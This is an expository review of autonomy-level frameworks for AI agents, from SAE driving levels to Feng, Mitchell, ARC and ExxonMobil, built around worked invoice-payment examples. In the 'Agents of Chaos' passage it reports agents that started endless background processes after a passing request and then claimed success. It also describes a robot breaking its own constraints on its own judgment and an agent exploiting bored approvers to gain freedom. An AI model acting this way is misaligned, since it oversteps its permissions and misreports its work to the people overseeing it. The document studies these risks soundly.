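# Autonomy levels for AI agents and their limits on high-stakes work

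## What autonomy levels measure and what a limit for high-stakes work would be

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools to reach a goal. The tools can be anything a program can operate, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. An agent's autonomy is how far its owner has set it up to act without a person's involvement. Researchers, companies and public bodies grade autonomy on scales that usually have four to six steps, called autonomy levels. The numbering differs between scales, so "Level 3" on one can mean a different degree of autonomy from "Level 3" on another.

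Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the literature and found no standard definition of "agent". They note that OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic writes of systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent, alongside interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. A scale of autonomy therefore measures only one of these dimensions, and it does not measure how well the agent does its job.

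One reason to grade an agent's autonomy is that users need to know when it will wait for them. Lassiter and Bent cite an experiment by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over from it. The people who answer for an agent, such as a risk officer or a regulator, also want a short label they can attach rules to. This second use is harder to get right, especially in work where a mistake could injure a patient or empty a bank account.

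### From undersea vehicles to cars

The scales descend from a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles, which Sheridan and Verplank published in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, the person has only a limited time to veto the action. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken these descriptions more seriously than expected.

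The middle steps were meant to keep people involved in the task. Engineers had mostly given each task either to the person or to the machine, and people who only watch a machine lose track of what it is doing. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested several levels on a simulated control task. When the automation failed, performance recovered less well if the operator had not been carrying out the task by hand. This suggests that having a person supervise a highly autonomous system may not be enough to make it safe.

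A single scale from "person" to "machine" also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A hospital monitor, for example, may collect and analyse readings on its own while a nurse makes every treatment decision. The model was meant to help designers decide how much to automate, and one of its secondary criteria was the risk of a decision or action.

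The best-known modern scale is for driving automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued it in 2014 as J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2026), describes six levels. Level 0 has no automation. At Level 1 the system supports either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it supports both, while a driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system drives under defined conditions, and a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 the system still drives only under defined conditions, but nobody has to take over to keep the car safe. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's driverless cars as its example of this level. At Level 5 the system drives wherever and whenever a human could.

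Those defined conditions are called the operational design domain. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) reproduces SAE's definition, which begins "the specific conditions under which a given driving automation system" is to function. These conditions can include road types, weather, daylight, speed and geography. One of SAE's examples is a driverless truck that may run only by day, inside one seaport and along set roads to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

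The pairing of level and domain matters more than the level number alone. The previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), explains that a system's role is "orthogonal" to the conditions in which it operates, but combines the two into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of any system at Levels 1 to 4 must therefore give both the level and the conditions, a pair the document calls a usage specification. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on closed tracks without obstacles. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder job and needs better technology, even though its level is lower.

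An SAE level specifies what the system and the person are each supposed to do, not how well the system performs. The manufacturer assigns the level from the design, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car still counts, for the purpose of the level, as ready to take over.

SAE International attaches no safety requirements to its levels, and it notes in the current edition that the document is not a safety standard. Governments can set their own requirements. China published the final text of its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems in September 2026, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

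### What a level leaves out

For AI agents, the closest equivalent of an operational design domain is scope, meaning the systems, data and actions that an agent can reach. Some writers call it agency or action-space. Four more properties matter in serious work, and in ordinary talk people conflate all of them with autonomy.

In the table's example, an agent deletes old drafts from one company folder every night. Nobody approves the deletions, and a recycle bin keeps deleted files for 30 days. The table changes one property at a time and keeps the agent's autonomy and the other four properties the same.

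| Property | Meaning | A change in this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the agent is technically able to do, whatever its permissions | A new model, with equally good test results, could also write a program that empties a database. The agent has no access to any database. |
| Scope | The systems, data and actions it can reach | The owner adds a second folder of equally unimportant drafts. |
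| Trust | The confidence people place in it on the evidence of its tests and record | Six months pass without a wrong deletion. |
| Criticality | How severe the harm would be if its work went wrong | Staff begin to keep signed contracts in the folder. The recycle bin is still there. |
| Reversibility | Whether, how fast and at what cost people can undo an action | The owner switches off the recycle bin. The folder still holds only drafts that nobody needs. |

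Real changes seldom affect only one of these factors. Wider scope usually raises criticality, and a new model usually has a shorter track record than the old one. It is still useful to distinguish the factors because each problem has a different remedy. An owner can reduce permissions if the scope is too wide, add a recycle bin if actions are hard to reverse, and do more testing if there is too little evidence. An owner who knows only that the agent runs at a high autonomy level cannot tell which remedy is needed.

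Some frameworks score several of these factors separately. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, give organisations a method for sorting their own agents into three risk tiers. An assessor scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3, including autonomy, action authority, system reach, blast radius (how widely harm would spread) and reversibility. Trust is not one of the dimensions, so a year of operation without problems does not change an agent's score.

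### Caps, validation and oversight

Frameworks can set quite different requirements for high-stakes work, and these are easy to confuse.

An autonomy cap is a rule that forbids autonomy above a stated level for a stated kind of work. For example, a cap could forbid agents from prescribing opioids without a doctor's approval. Sector-specific validation is evidence of safety or performance that a developer must produce for one field before anyone uses the agent there. A good record in banking would not count towards use in a clinic. A developer who passes validation may go ahead, possibly at a high autonomy level, whereas a cap applies however good the evidence is, until someone changes the rule.

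Human oversight is the least specific of these demands, because it covers very different arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the agent carries it out. With a human on the loop, a person sets bounds in advance, watches the agent and can stop it, but does not approve each action. A checkpoint, a fixed point in a workflow where the agent must wait for a person, falls between the two. Requiring a human in the loop is in effect a cap on autonomy, because it excludes every level at which the agent acts alone, while requiring only a human on the loop still allows a great deal of autonomy.

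Oversight rules can also apply to every level of autonomy. The human factors standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires designers to give users an active role through meaningful tasks "regardless of the level of automation". The reasoning is that people who only watch a system cannot stay aware of its state and are slower to respond in emergencies. People also tend to over-trust automated systems, especially ones that have been reliable, which is known as automation bias. A clerk who has approved two thousand correct payments in a row may well approve the next one without reading it, even though the process formally still has a human in the loop.

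### Which way the reasoning runs

Frameworks connect autonomy and stakes in one of two directions. In the first, an organisation chooses an autonomy level, which then determines the controls, often together with other scores. ARC works like this. The assessor picks one of five levels, which run from the user as operator to the user as observer, and scores the agent on the twelve dimensions. A single score of 3, or the top autonomy level, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. For that tier, Liu and colleagues prescribe controls such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and they add that the board may have to approve the agent. Their illustrative profile for physical agents, a group that includes surgical robots and self-driving cars, combines the top autonomy level with the worst possible scores for blast radius and reversibility. Such an agent gets the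 heaviest set of controls, but the method doesn't require the organisation to choose a lower autonomy level.

China's driving standard works the same way, since its requirements apply to makers of Level 3 or Level 4 systems. Lawmakers can also base duties on how a system is used, without referring to levels, as the EU did in its AI Act.

The opposite approach starts from the stakes. The rule-maker considers how bad and how lasting a mistake would be, and uses that to set the highest autonomy level anyone may use. Only this approach produces a cap. If $L$ is the autonomy level and $s$ the stakes, the first approach gives a set of controls $C(L, s)$ for every $L$, whereas a cap is a condition, $L \le L_{\max}(s)$. A framework contains a cap if no safeguards, however strict, would let an organisation run an agent at the top level on the most dangerous work the framework covers, and otherwise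 it contains only controls.

The case for caps is strongest where a harm is both grave and permanent, because monitoring can then only record the damage. The case against them is that a fixed cap doesn't respond to evidence. An agent may come to make fewer mistakes than the person who approves its work, and the cap would still require that person's approval. Liu and colleagues face a similar objection to their own, milder scheme. They concede that Britain's National Health Service adopted ambient voice technology, which drafts notes from spoken consultations, despite its high-risk features, and that it drastically improved efficiency. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That is a decent argument for strict controls, but a cap needs the further claim that no controls would be good enough. Mitchell and co-authors, whom they cite, do go that far and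 argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents for any kind of work.

### An agent that pays invoices

Frameworks are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Payment is a natural choice because Liu and colleagues list agents that carry out purchases, payments and claims as a separate type. The example here is an invented agent that does ordinary work for a mid-sized manufacturer. It reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to purchase orders and pays them.

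| Step | Tool and permission | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Read access to the invoice mailbox | There is nothing to undo. |
| Match it to the order | Read access to purchase orders, delivery records and the supplier register | A clerk can redo the match in minutes. |
| Record it | Write access to the accounting ledger | A correcting entry fixes it the same day, at almost no cost. |
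| Pay it | Payment orders from one bank account, only to suppliers on the register | Cancelling is free until the bank sends the day's payments at 5 p.m. After that the money comes back only if the recipient cooperates or the bank manages to recall it. |

The agent cannot add suppliers to the register or change their bank details. It handles about 400 invoices a month, totaling around $700,000. Most are for $200 to $5,000, and a handful are for as much as $80,000. In its usual setting, the agent pays without asking anyone whenever the invoice, order and delivery record agree, and it passes every mismatch to a clerk. The company could tighten that setting so that the clerk approves each payment, or loosen it so that the agent also settles mismatches.

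The harm from a mistake also varies. If the agent pays a regular supplier $300 twice, the supplier will probably credit the next bill. If a fraudster has talked a clerk into changing a supplier's account number, the agent may send $80,000 to the wrong account, which may be empty by the next morning. The model, permissions and autonomy setting are the same in both cases, so a single level for the whole agent has to cover both a nuisance and a serious loss.

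## Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents: five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades an agent by what it leaves for its user to do. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The ARC risk tiers use these roles unchanged, while Singapore's national guidance on AI agents and *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapt them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and included only products at Level 2 or above.

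The "user" here is the person or system that makes the initial request. If a chatbot passes a question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user.

### One research task at five levels

Feng and colleagues explain the levels with one example. A user asks an agent to help explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent can browse the web, operate the programs on a computer it shares with the user, run code and write documents. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same at each level, and only the division of work between the user and the agent changes.

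At Level 1, the user is an **operator** who plans the work, and the agent helps on demand. For example, the agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code completions when the user charts data in a code editor. The agent may propose an action but carries it out only after the user approves. The user makes the judgements, such as which data source is more reliable.

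With the user as **collaborator** (Level 2), the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the steps. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent reports a paywall, the user decides to skip that article. Both put their findings in a shared document, where the user can rewrite anything the agent has written. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or invents references, the user can take over and finish the step by hand.

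At Level 3, the user is a **consultant**. The agent plans and does most of the work, and the user influences it by sending comments. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before any quantitative analysis, so the agent regenerates its plan without the analysis step. It also asks the user which parts of the literature deserve a closer look and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and have it redo a step, but may be unable to edit its output or take control.

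When the user is an **approver** (Level 4), the agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. After that, the agent contacts the user only when it cannot resolve a failure, lacks a credential or needs approval for a consequential action. In the example, it asks for database passwords and a key to an analysis tool, and if the user has no key, it changes the analysis so that it doesn't need one. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm a casual format with bullet points. A Level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report, but this one has already chosen a format and needs only a yes or no.

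When the user is an **observer** (Level 5), the agent works without user input. It plans, downloads government datasets, writes the analysis code and revises the report over several rounds. When it meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way around it. The user can read the activity logs and stop everything with an emergency off switch, but cannot redirect the agent.

| Level and user's role | Controls the developer must provide | Systems the essay placed there in June 2025 |
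|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Planning by the user; the agent acts only on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2, collaborator | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3, consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approvals | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4, approver | Requests for approval of consequential actions; approval conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
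| 5, observer | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

These controls follow a different order from those on the driving scale. At SAE Level 3, a driver must still be ready to take over, but the user of a Level 3 agent may already have lost the means to do so. Anyone who assumes that Level 3 means the same for agents as for cars will expect more of a human fallback than the definition requires.

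### Autonomy as a design decision

The example illustrates the essay's main argument. If the same model with the same tools can work at any of the five levels, then the developer chooses the agent's level, and its capability does not determine it. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, which gives it low autonomy, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple, narrow task.

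Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from scope, which they call agency. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little agency but high autonomy, because it can process calculations in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency but little autonomy.

Autonomy is only partly independent of capability. A developer can always make a capable agent stop more often. They can just as easily remove the stops from a weak agent, but its work will then go wrong. Capability therefore sets a practical ceiling on autonomy, and the developer chooses how far below it to stay. "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" comes close to this point in stating that capability and environment "can clearly influence autonomy".

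The idea of a ceiling appeared earlier, in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). *Levels of AGI* grades AI systems by how well they perform compared with skilled people and by how general their abilities are. It also sets out six levels of autonomy: no AI, AI as a tool, as a consultant, as a collaborator, as an expert and as an agent. These names are easy to confuse with Feng's because they describe the software rather than the user. The "consultant" at Level 2 is an AI system that summarises documents when someone asks, while the "consultant" at Feng's Level 3 is a person.

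Morris and colleagues estimate the AI capability that "unlocks" each level of autonomy. They think AI as a consultant likely becomes possible with a narrow system at the level of a human expert, or with an early form of general AI. The top level, a fully autonomous agent, would probably need general AI that outperforms 99 per cent of skilled adults, and in 2023 they listed it as not yet unlocked. They also tie the top three levels to particular skills, including learning when to ask a person for help.

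Feng and colleagues' scale differs less from this approach than they suggest. They present it as a break, arguing that powerful capabilities are useful at every level, not only the high ones. But Morris and colleagues also write that capabilities unlock ways of working without determining them, and that a low level may remain preferable for some tasks however good the AI becomes. They point out that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people may want a car with no automation for teaching a learner, for a driving test or for weather in which the sensors fail. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) accordingly interprets Morris and colleagues' autonomy levels as human deployment choices.

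On the older scale, though, a level can be premature, because Morris and colleagues roughly predict how good a system must be before that level is likely to work. Feng's scale has no such threshold, and neither scale has a threshold for stakes. The risks in the older paper's table are mostly broad social ones, such as loss of skills at the tool level and mass job losses at the expert level, which would not help a hospital or a bank choose a setting for a particular task.

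Lassiter and Bent's survey describes a third scale, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which grades a system by how much of the work it can do alone, from a single automated task up to all tasks without oversight. It is closer to a capability scale than the other two. An agent could rank high on it and low on Feng's if its owner required it to ask before every step.

### The case for forbidding the top level

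*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these papers to set a firm limit. Its four authors, all from the AI company Hugging Face, grade agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between two paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth it also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. People write all the available functions at the first four levels, while the paper's table lists "System" as having control at the fifth.

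Their limit takes no account of how critical the work is. The best argument for this is that a limit based on stakes would require someone to estimate, before the agent runs, how bad a mistake could be. When developers have written every function the agent can call, they can go through the list and block the dangerous ones, for example by cutting off communication with third parties. An agent that can write and run any code has no such list. Mitchell and colleagues note that it could create security breaches that no developer foresaw, and that operations which are safe individually can combine into something harmful. The importance of the assigned task is then little help in estimating the damage the agent could do. An agent that tidies up files could do roughly as much damage as one with a more sensitive job, if both have the same machine and the same freedom to program it.

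They also compare the risks and benefits of greater autonomy across a list of values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Risks to safety, security and privacy all grow as autonomy rises. They find many foreseeable harms and "no clear benefit" from giving up human control entirely, since agents that leave people some control can deliver much of the value. Their historical example is from 1980, when computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

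The argument has weak points. Taken literally, the top row of the table covers any coding agent that writes and runs a ten-line script, even on a locked-down test machine with a programmer watching. The text is narrower and refers to code "beyond predefined constraints". On that reading, the ban covers agents that nobody has effectively contained, which is easier to defend but much less sweeping than the title. The 1980 alarm involved one of the most critical decisions there is, so it supports a human check on decisions of that kind but is much weaker evidence for one on spreadsheet work. Some of the benefits the authors list, such as assistance to users, also keep increasing up to the highest level of autonomy. The authors reply to advocates of fully autonomous general AI, who hope it will help with climate change and hunger, that people should keep some control over such a system too.

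Feng and colleagues cite this paper but still include a Level 5. They concede that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody steps in. One of the two kinds of exception they allow is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. This exception could be compatible with the narrower version of the ban, provided that the environment stays closed.

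The other exception applies when the material is so complex that users cannot follow it. Their interventions may then introduce errors that the agent would have avoided, and a developer may be able to demonstrate this. That is a fair point about quality, but such a demonstration will usually concern average results. An unsupervised agent can do better on average than a supervised one and still have worse rare failures, because nobody could correct it halfway. Rare failures matter most in high-stakes work, so the case for this exception is much stronger in economic research than in surgery.

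### Advice about stakes

Feng and colleagues call Level 1 agents "well-suited for high-stakes, high-expertise workflows", where an inaccurate action would have serious consequences or a lack of user involvement could cause legal trouble. They consider Level 4 ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, because the agent saves the user effort and its mistakes do little harm. They also warn that Level 4 agents often store passwords and other credentials, and that higher autonomy gives attackers more opportunities.

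"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" offers this as advice. It does not define high stakes, require agents in high-stakes work to stay at Level 1, or ask for separate evidence from medicine, finance or any other sector. It also describes a route to higher autonomy in such work, since a developer could argue that a Level 3 agent is safe in "certain high-stakes contexts" because it will consult the user before acting. Four of the five levels include oversight, but the paper does not require anyone to choose one of those four.

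### Autonomy certificates

The proposal closest to a cap is the autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which a particular agent may operate, given its technical specifications (model, prompts and tools) and its environment. A third party would issue it, and Feng and colleagues suggest a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

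A developer who wants a certificate deploys the agent privately for testing and submits an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a certain autonomy level and no higher. It is modeled on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer then runs its own private evaluations. If the agent behaves as described, the issuer grants the certificate. Otherwise, it asks for a revised agent or case. The certificate goes into the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

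The certificate can be invalidated by changes to the agent or its surroundings, such as a new tool that can manipulate a database or a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer must then repeat the procedure, although a small update could get a quicker review.

Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help with risk assessment. Evaluators could focus on long-term planning in agents certified for Levels 4 and 5, and on the components that determine when the agent consults the user in those certified for Levels 2 and 3. Certificates could also help developers combine agents. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions. A team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it.

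A certificate would limit an agent's autonomy, but the limit would not depend on the stakes of the agent's work. The developer picks the level to apply for, and the issuer checks that the agent stays within it. Suppose a company applied for a Level 5 certificate for an agent that sets drug doses. If the agent behaved as its autonomy case described, the proposed procedure would give the issuer no reason to refuse. An issuer could add a rule about hospitals, since the environment is part of the certificate, but the essay does not propose one.

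Even an accurate label may be a poor guide to an agent's risk. Feng and colleagues make this point about company safety policies that treat an AI system's ability to earn its own revenue as a warning sign. A Level 5 agent might meet that threshold while a Level 4 agent does not, but if the Level 4 agent needs only one click of approval from its user, the two are about equally risky.

Issuers would also start with little evidence. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on the 30 agents in their index and found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four. Of the 240 safety-related entries, 135 were empty.

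### What assisted evaluation measures

To back up an autonomy case, somebody has to measure autonomy. Ordinary benchmarks count completed tasks, which is a measure of capability. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead, in which a user stands by to help. The user can be a person or another AI agent, and keeps a log of every intervention. The procedure has three steps:

1. The evaluator fixes a success threshold $T$ and runs the agent on the tasks with no help at all. An agent that reaches $T$ counts as Level 5.
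2. If it falls short, the user gives the kind of help typical of Level 4, meaning approvals and rejections. If that is not enough, the next round adds the advice typical of Level 3, and so on downwards.
3. Once the agent reaches $T$, the evaluator reads the logs and assigns the level that best matches the help the user gave.

Placing an agent at Level 1 this way takes five rounds. To save money, the evaluator can start at the level that seems most likely and then move up or down.

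The method finds the least help with which the agent succeeds. If $a(h)$ is the agent's success rate with an amount of help $h$, the result is

$$h^*(T) = \min\{h : a(h) \ge T\}.$$

$a(h)$ depends heavily on capability, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's central claim that autonomy and capability are separate. Suppose an agent completes 62 per cent of its tasks alone, 81 per cent with approvals and 90 per cent with advice. It is a Level 4 agent at a threshold of 80 per cent, Level 5 at 60 per cent and Level 3 at 90 per cent. If the developer swaps in a better model that completes 85 per cent alone, the agent rises to Level 5 at the original threshold, even though nobody has changed when it asks for help. Easier tasks would have the same effect.

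The test does detect some design choices. An agent with a hard stop before every payment will stall in the first round because nobody answers. But an agent that prefers to ask and carries on after a minute without a reply would pass that round and count as Level 5, though it might behave like a Level 3 agent in daily use, with a user who answers. The test can also rate an agent too low. A poor agent gets a low level even if its owner lets it run, and make mistakes, unattended.

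Measuring the least help an agent needs to succeed also does not provide the evidence that a certificate requires. An autonomy case must show that the agent goes no higher than its level, so the evaluator needs to know whether the agent ever goes ahead when it should have stopped.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) shows that agents capable of doing a task often fail to ask for the information they need. Its tasks withhold necessary information and test whether the agent notices. Agents passed 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks when given complete information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. A user who waits to be consulted can't help an agent that never asks. However, rewarding a mid-sized model for well-judged questions during training improved both its questions and its results, and the gains carried over to other domains.

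### Whether agents recognise when to defer

The consultant and approver levels both rely on the agent to contact the user at the right moment. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question. They list two more about Level 4: how to keep bored users from approving everything, and how to detect an agent that exploits their boredom to gain more freedom.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to agents and robots. At Level 0 a factory arm repeats fixed motions, and at Level 1 a grammar checker suggests corrections. At Level 2 a system handles well-defined subtasks alone, as a robot vacuum does. At Level 3 the agent must be able to decide when to hand control back, like a surgical robot that sutures a wound unaided but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. At Level 4 the agent works continuously within constraints and a person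 can override it, and at Level 5 it works in all conditions without oversight.

Mirsky does not limit dangerous work to low levels of autonomy, as the surgical robot shows. The paper mainly argues that machines should sometimes override people, as a guide dog does when it refuses to step into traffic. At Level 4, an agent could also break its own constraints. For instance, a warehouse robot might leave its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. A regulator who relies on the fence to contain the robot would want to know in advance that it might leave.

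Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, including Mirsky, applied this scale to working agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and were free to try to break them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and unrestricted access to the command line of their own virtual machines. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the agents took actions appropriate to Mirsky's Level 4 but understood what they were doing at Level 2. They could install software and rewrite their own configuration, but did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owner. Some responded to a passing request by starting a background process with no end point, then reported success.

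The same agents also asked for help often, and usually defaulted to requesting detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no change after they fixed it. The problem was more the timing of the questions than their number, since an agent can ask about routine steps and then do something irreversible without asking. The researchers were looking for failures and documented eleven cases, so the study can't establish how common such failures are.

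*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models judged 156 short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They then had to carry out 48 of these as tasks with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when doing the work than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent.

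Most of the scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in one feature. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models went ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points, and made no difference for the model whose decisions most often matched those of the human reviewers. These figures are rough, because about half of the pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else. The three reviewers also often disagreed, so when a model should ask is partly a matter of opinion.

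When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit written policy, however, they followed it with a balanced accuracy of 97 per cent or more. At the approver level, an owner who lists the actions that need approval can therefore expect much better behaviour than one who tells the agent to ask about anything important.

### The invoice agent on this scale

In its usual setting, the manufacturer's agent turns to a clerk only when the documents don't match, so it is a Level 4 agent with the clerk as approver. The advice that this level suits many lower-stakes decisions fits most of the agent's payments, which are small, but not the handful near $80,000.

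The other two settings are harder to place. An agent that needs the clerk to approve all 400 payments a month is probably at Level 4, the same level as one that shows the clerk only the mismatches. It still plans and does all the work and contacts the clerk only to approve a consequential action, as Level 4 describes. Level 1 also involves approval before actions, but there the user does the planning. If the agent settles even the mismatches by itself, it reaches Level 5 only once the company removes every means of stepping in except the off switch. The essay advises against that for most work but does not forbid it.

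It is also unclear who the user is. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) criticises autonomy frameworks for focusing on the person who deals directly with the agent, even though that person may not have chosen its autonomy level and may not be accountable for the results. At the manufacturer, the finance director would probably choose the level, while the clerk would have to explain a wrong payment.

The fraud case causes the most trouble. The invoice, order and delivery record still match when the register contains a false account number, so the agent meets no obstacle and pays without contacting anyone. The company could prevent this and keep the agent at Level 4 with two written conditions requiring the clerk's approval, one for payments above $10,000 and one for the first payment after any change of bank details.

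## ExxonMobil's framework: what an agent can do and what it may do

In July 2026, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil published *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework that gives every agent two ratings. The Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, describes what the agent is technically able to do. The Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, states how much autonomy the company permits. The idea comes from ordinary employment, where someone can be capable of doing a task alone and still need a manager's approval.

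Feng and colleagues had already treated autonomy as a design choice. Zheng and colleagues object that Feng's framework of five user roles has no procedure for assessing an agent's capability or the consequences of choosing the wrong level of autonomy. A company that agrees autonomy is a design choice therefore still doesn't know which level to choose.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) also reports that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define its authority in a given context. *ARC* (2026), a paper on robots unrelated to Liu and colleagues' risk tiers of the same name, gives the example of a robot that can work autonomously in a warehouse. The robot is just as capable in a care home, but that does not give it permission to work there with the same autonomy.

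### The two scales

| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, like a model that labels objects in camera images | Carry out one bounded task each time a person calls it ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people on decisions | Recommend, while people carry out everything ("instructions on") |
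| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a person has defined, such as analysing a dataset | Carry out a multi-step workflow under supervision ("eyes on") |
| 4 | Turn a goal into a plan and complete open-ended work, such as building a market report | Pursue a goal within constraints that people fix in advance, without approval of single steps ("mind on") |
| 5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run a whole operation, such as an unmanned factory | Make decisions within policies that people set beforehand, without their intervention ("mind off") |

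An agent's capability rating sets the highest level it is allowed. For example, a C3 agent can run at A1, A2 or A3. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to run at A1 to A3.

The most important boundary is between A3 and A4. At A3, a person must approve an action, the agent must be able to reverse it, or some mechanism must limit the damage. A coding agent that commits changes to a version-controlled repository meets the reversibility condition, but an agent that generates and executes commands for an industrial chemical process does not. At A4, these conditions no longer apply, so actions may be consequential or irreversible, and safety depends on how well people wrote the goals and constraints before the agent started.

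The capability levels describe kinds of behaviour and have no pass marks. Zheng and colleagues chose this so that the levels would stay valid as models change, since a scale tied to benchmark scores would soon be out of date. But an agent could plan and carry out whole workflows, get one in five wrong, and still count as C4. Morris and colleagues' older scale at least compared AI systems with skilled people. ExxonMobil's ceiling excludes only agents that cannot do a kind of work at all, so an agent that does the work badly can pass.

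The ceiling also fits simple software awkwardly. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent is highly autonomous on their scale, but it would probably rate C1 at ExxonMobil. It could then run only at A1, and a person would have to call it each time. This is partly because the allowed levels combine autonomy with scope, widening from a single task at A1 to a workflow at A3 and a whole organisation at A5. That leaves no obvious place for an agent that acts alone on a tiny task. The framework also has no separate scale for trust, although a company can raise an agent's allowed level as its confidence grows.

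### The decision procedure

An assessor chooses the allowed level in four steps:

1. Rate the capability of the complete system, which gives the ceiling.
2. Consider the agent at that ceiling and decide whether the risk is acceptable, given the potential impact, the reversibility of its actions, who is accountable and what would limit the damage.
3. If the risk is too high, go down one level and decide again.
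4. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, do not deploy the application in its current form. Redesign it.

The procedure therefore finds

$$A = \max\{a \le C : \text{the risk at level } a \text{ is acceptable}\},$$

where $C$ is the number of the capability level and $A$ that of the allowed level. The company may still choose a lower level than this.

Step 1 covers the complete system because several agents working together can do things that none can do alone. The World Economic Forum likewise recommends authorising such a group as one system. It adds the rule that the agent in charge cannot delegate authority it does not hold.

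For step 2, ExxonMobil uses a risk process with questionnaires and trained risk advisors, which it had already run for two years on other AI projects. Zheng and colleagues advise other organisations to use their own risk assessment or set one up. The paper does not include ExxonMobil's questionnaire, so an outsider can follow the other steps but not step 2, which determines most of the result.

### The drilling-data agent: C4, run at A3

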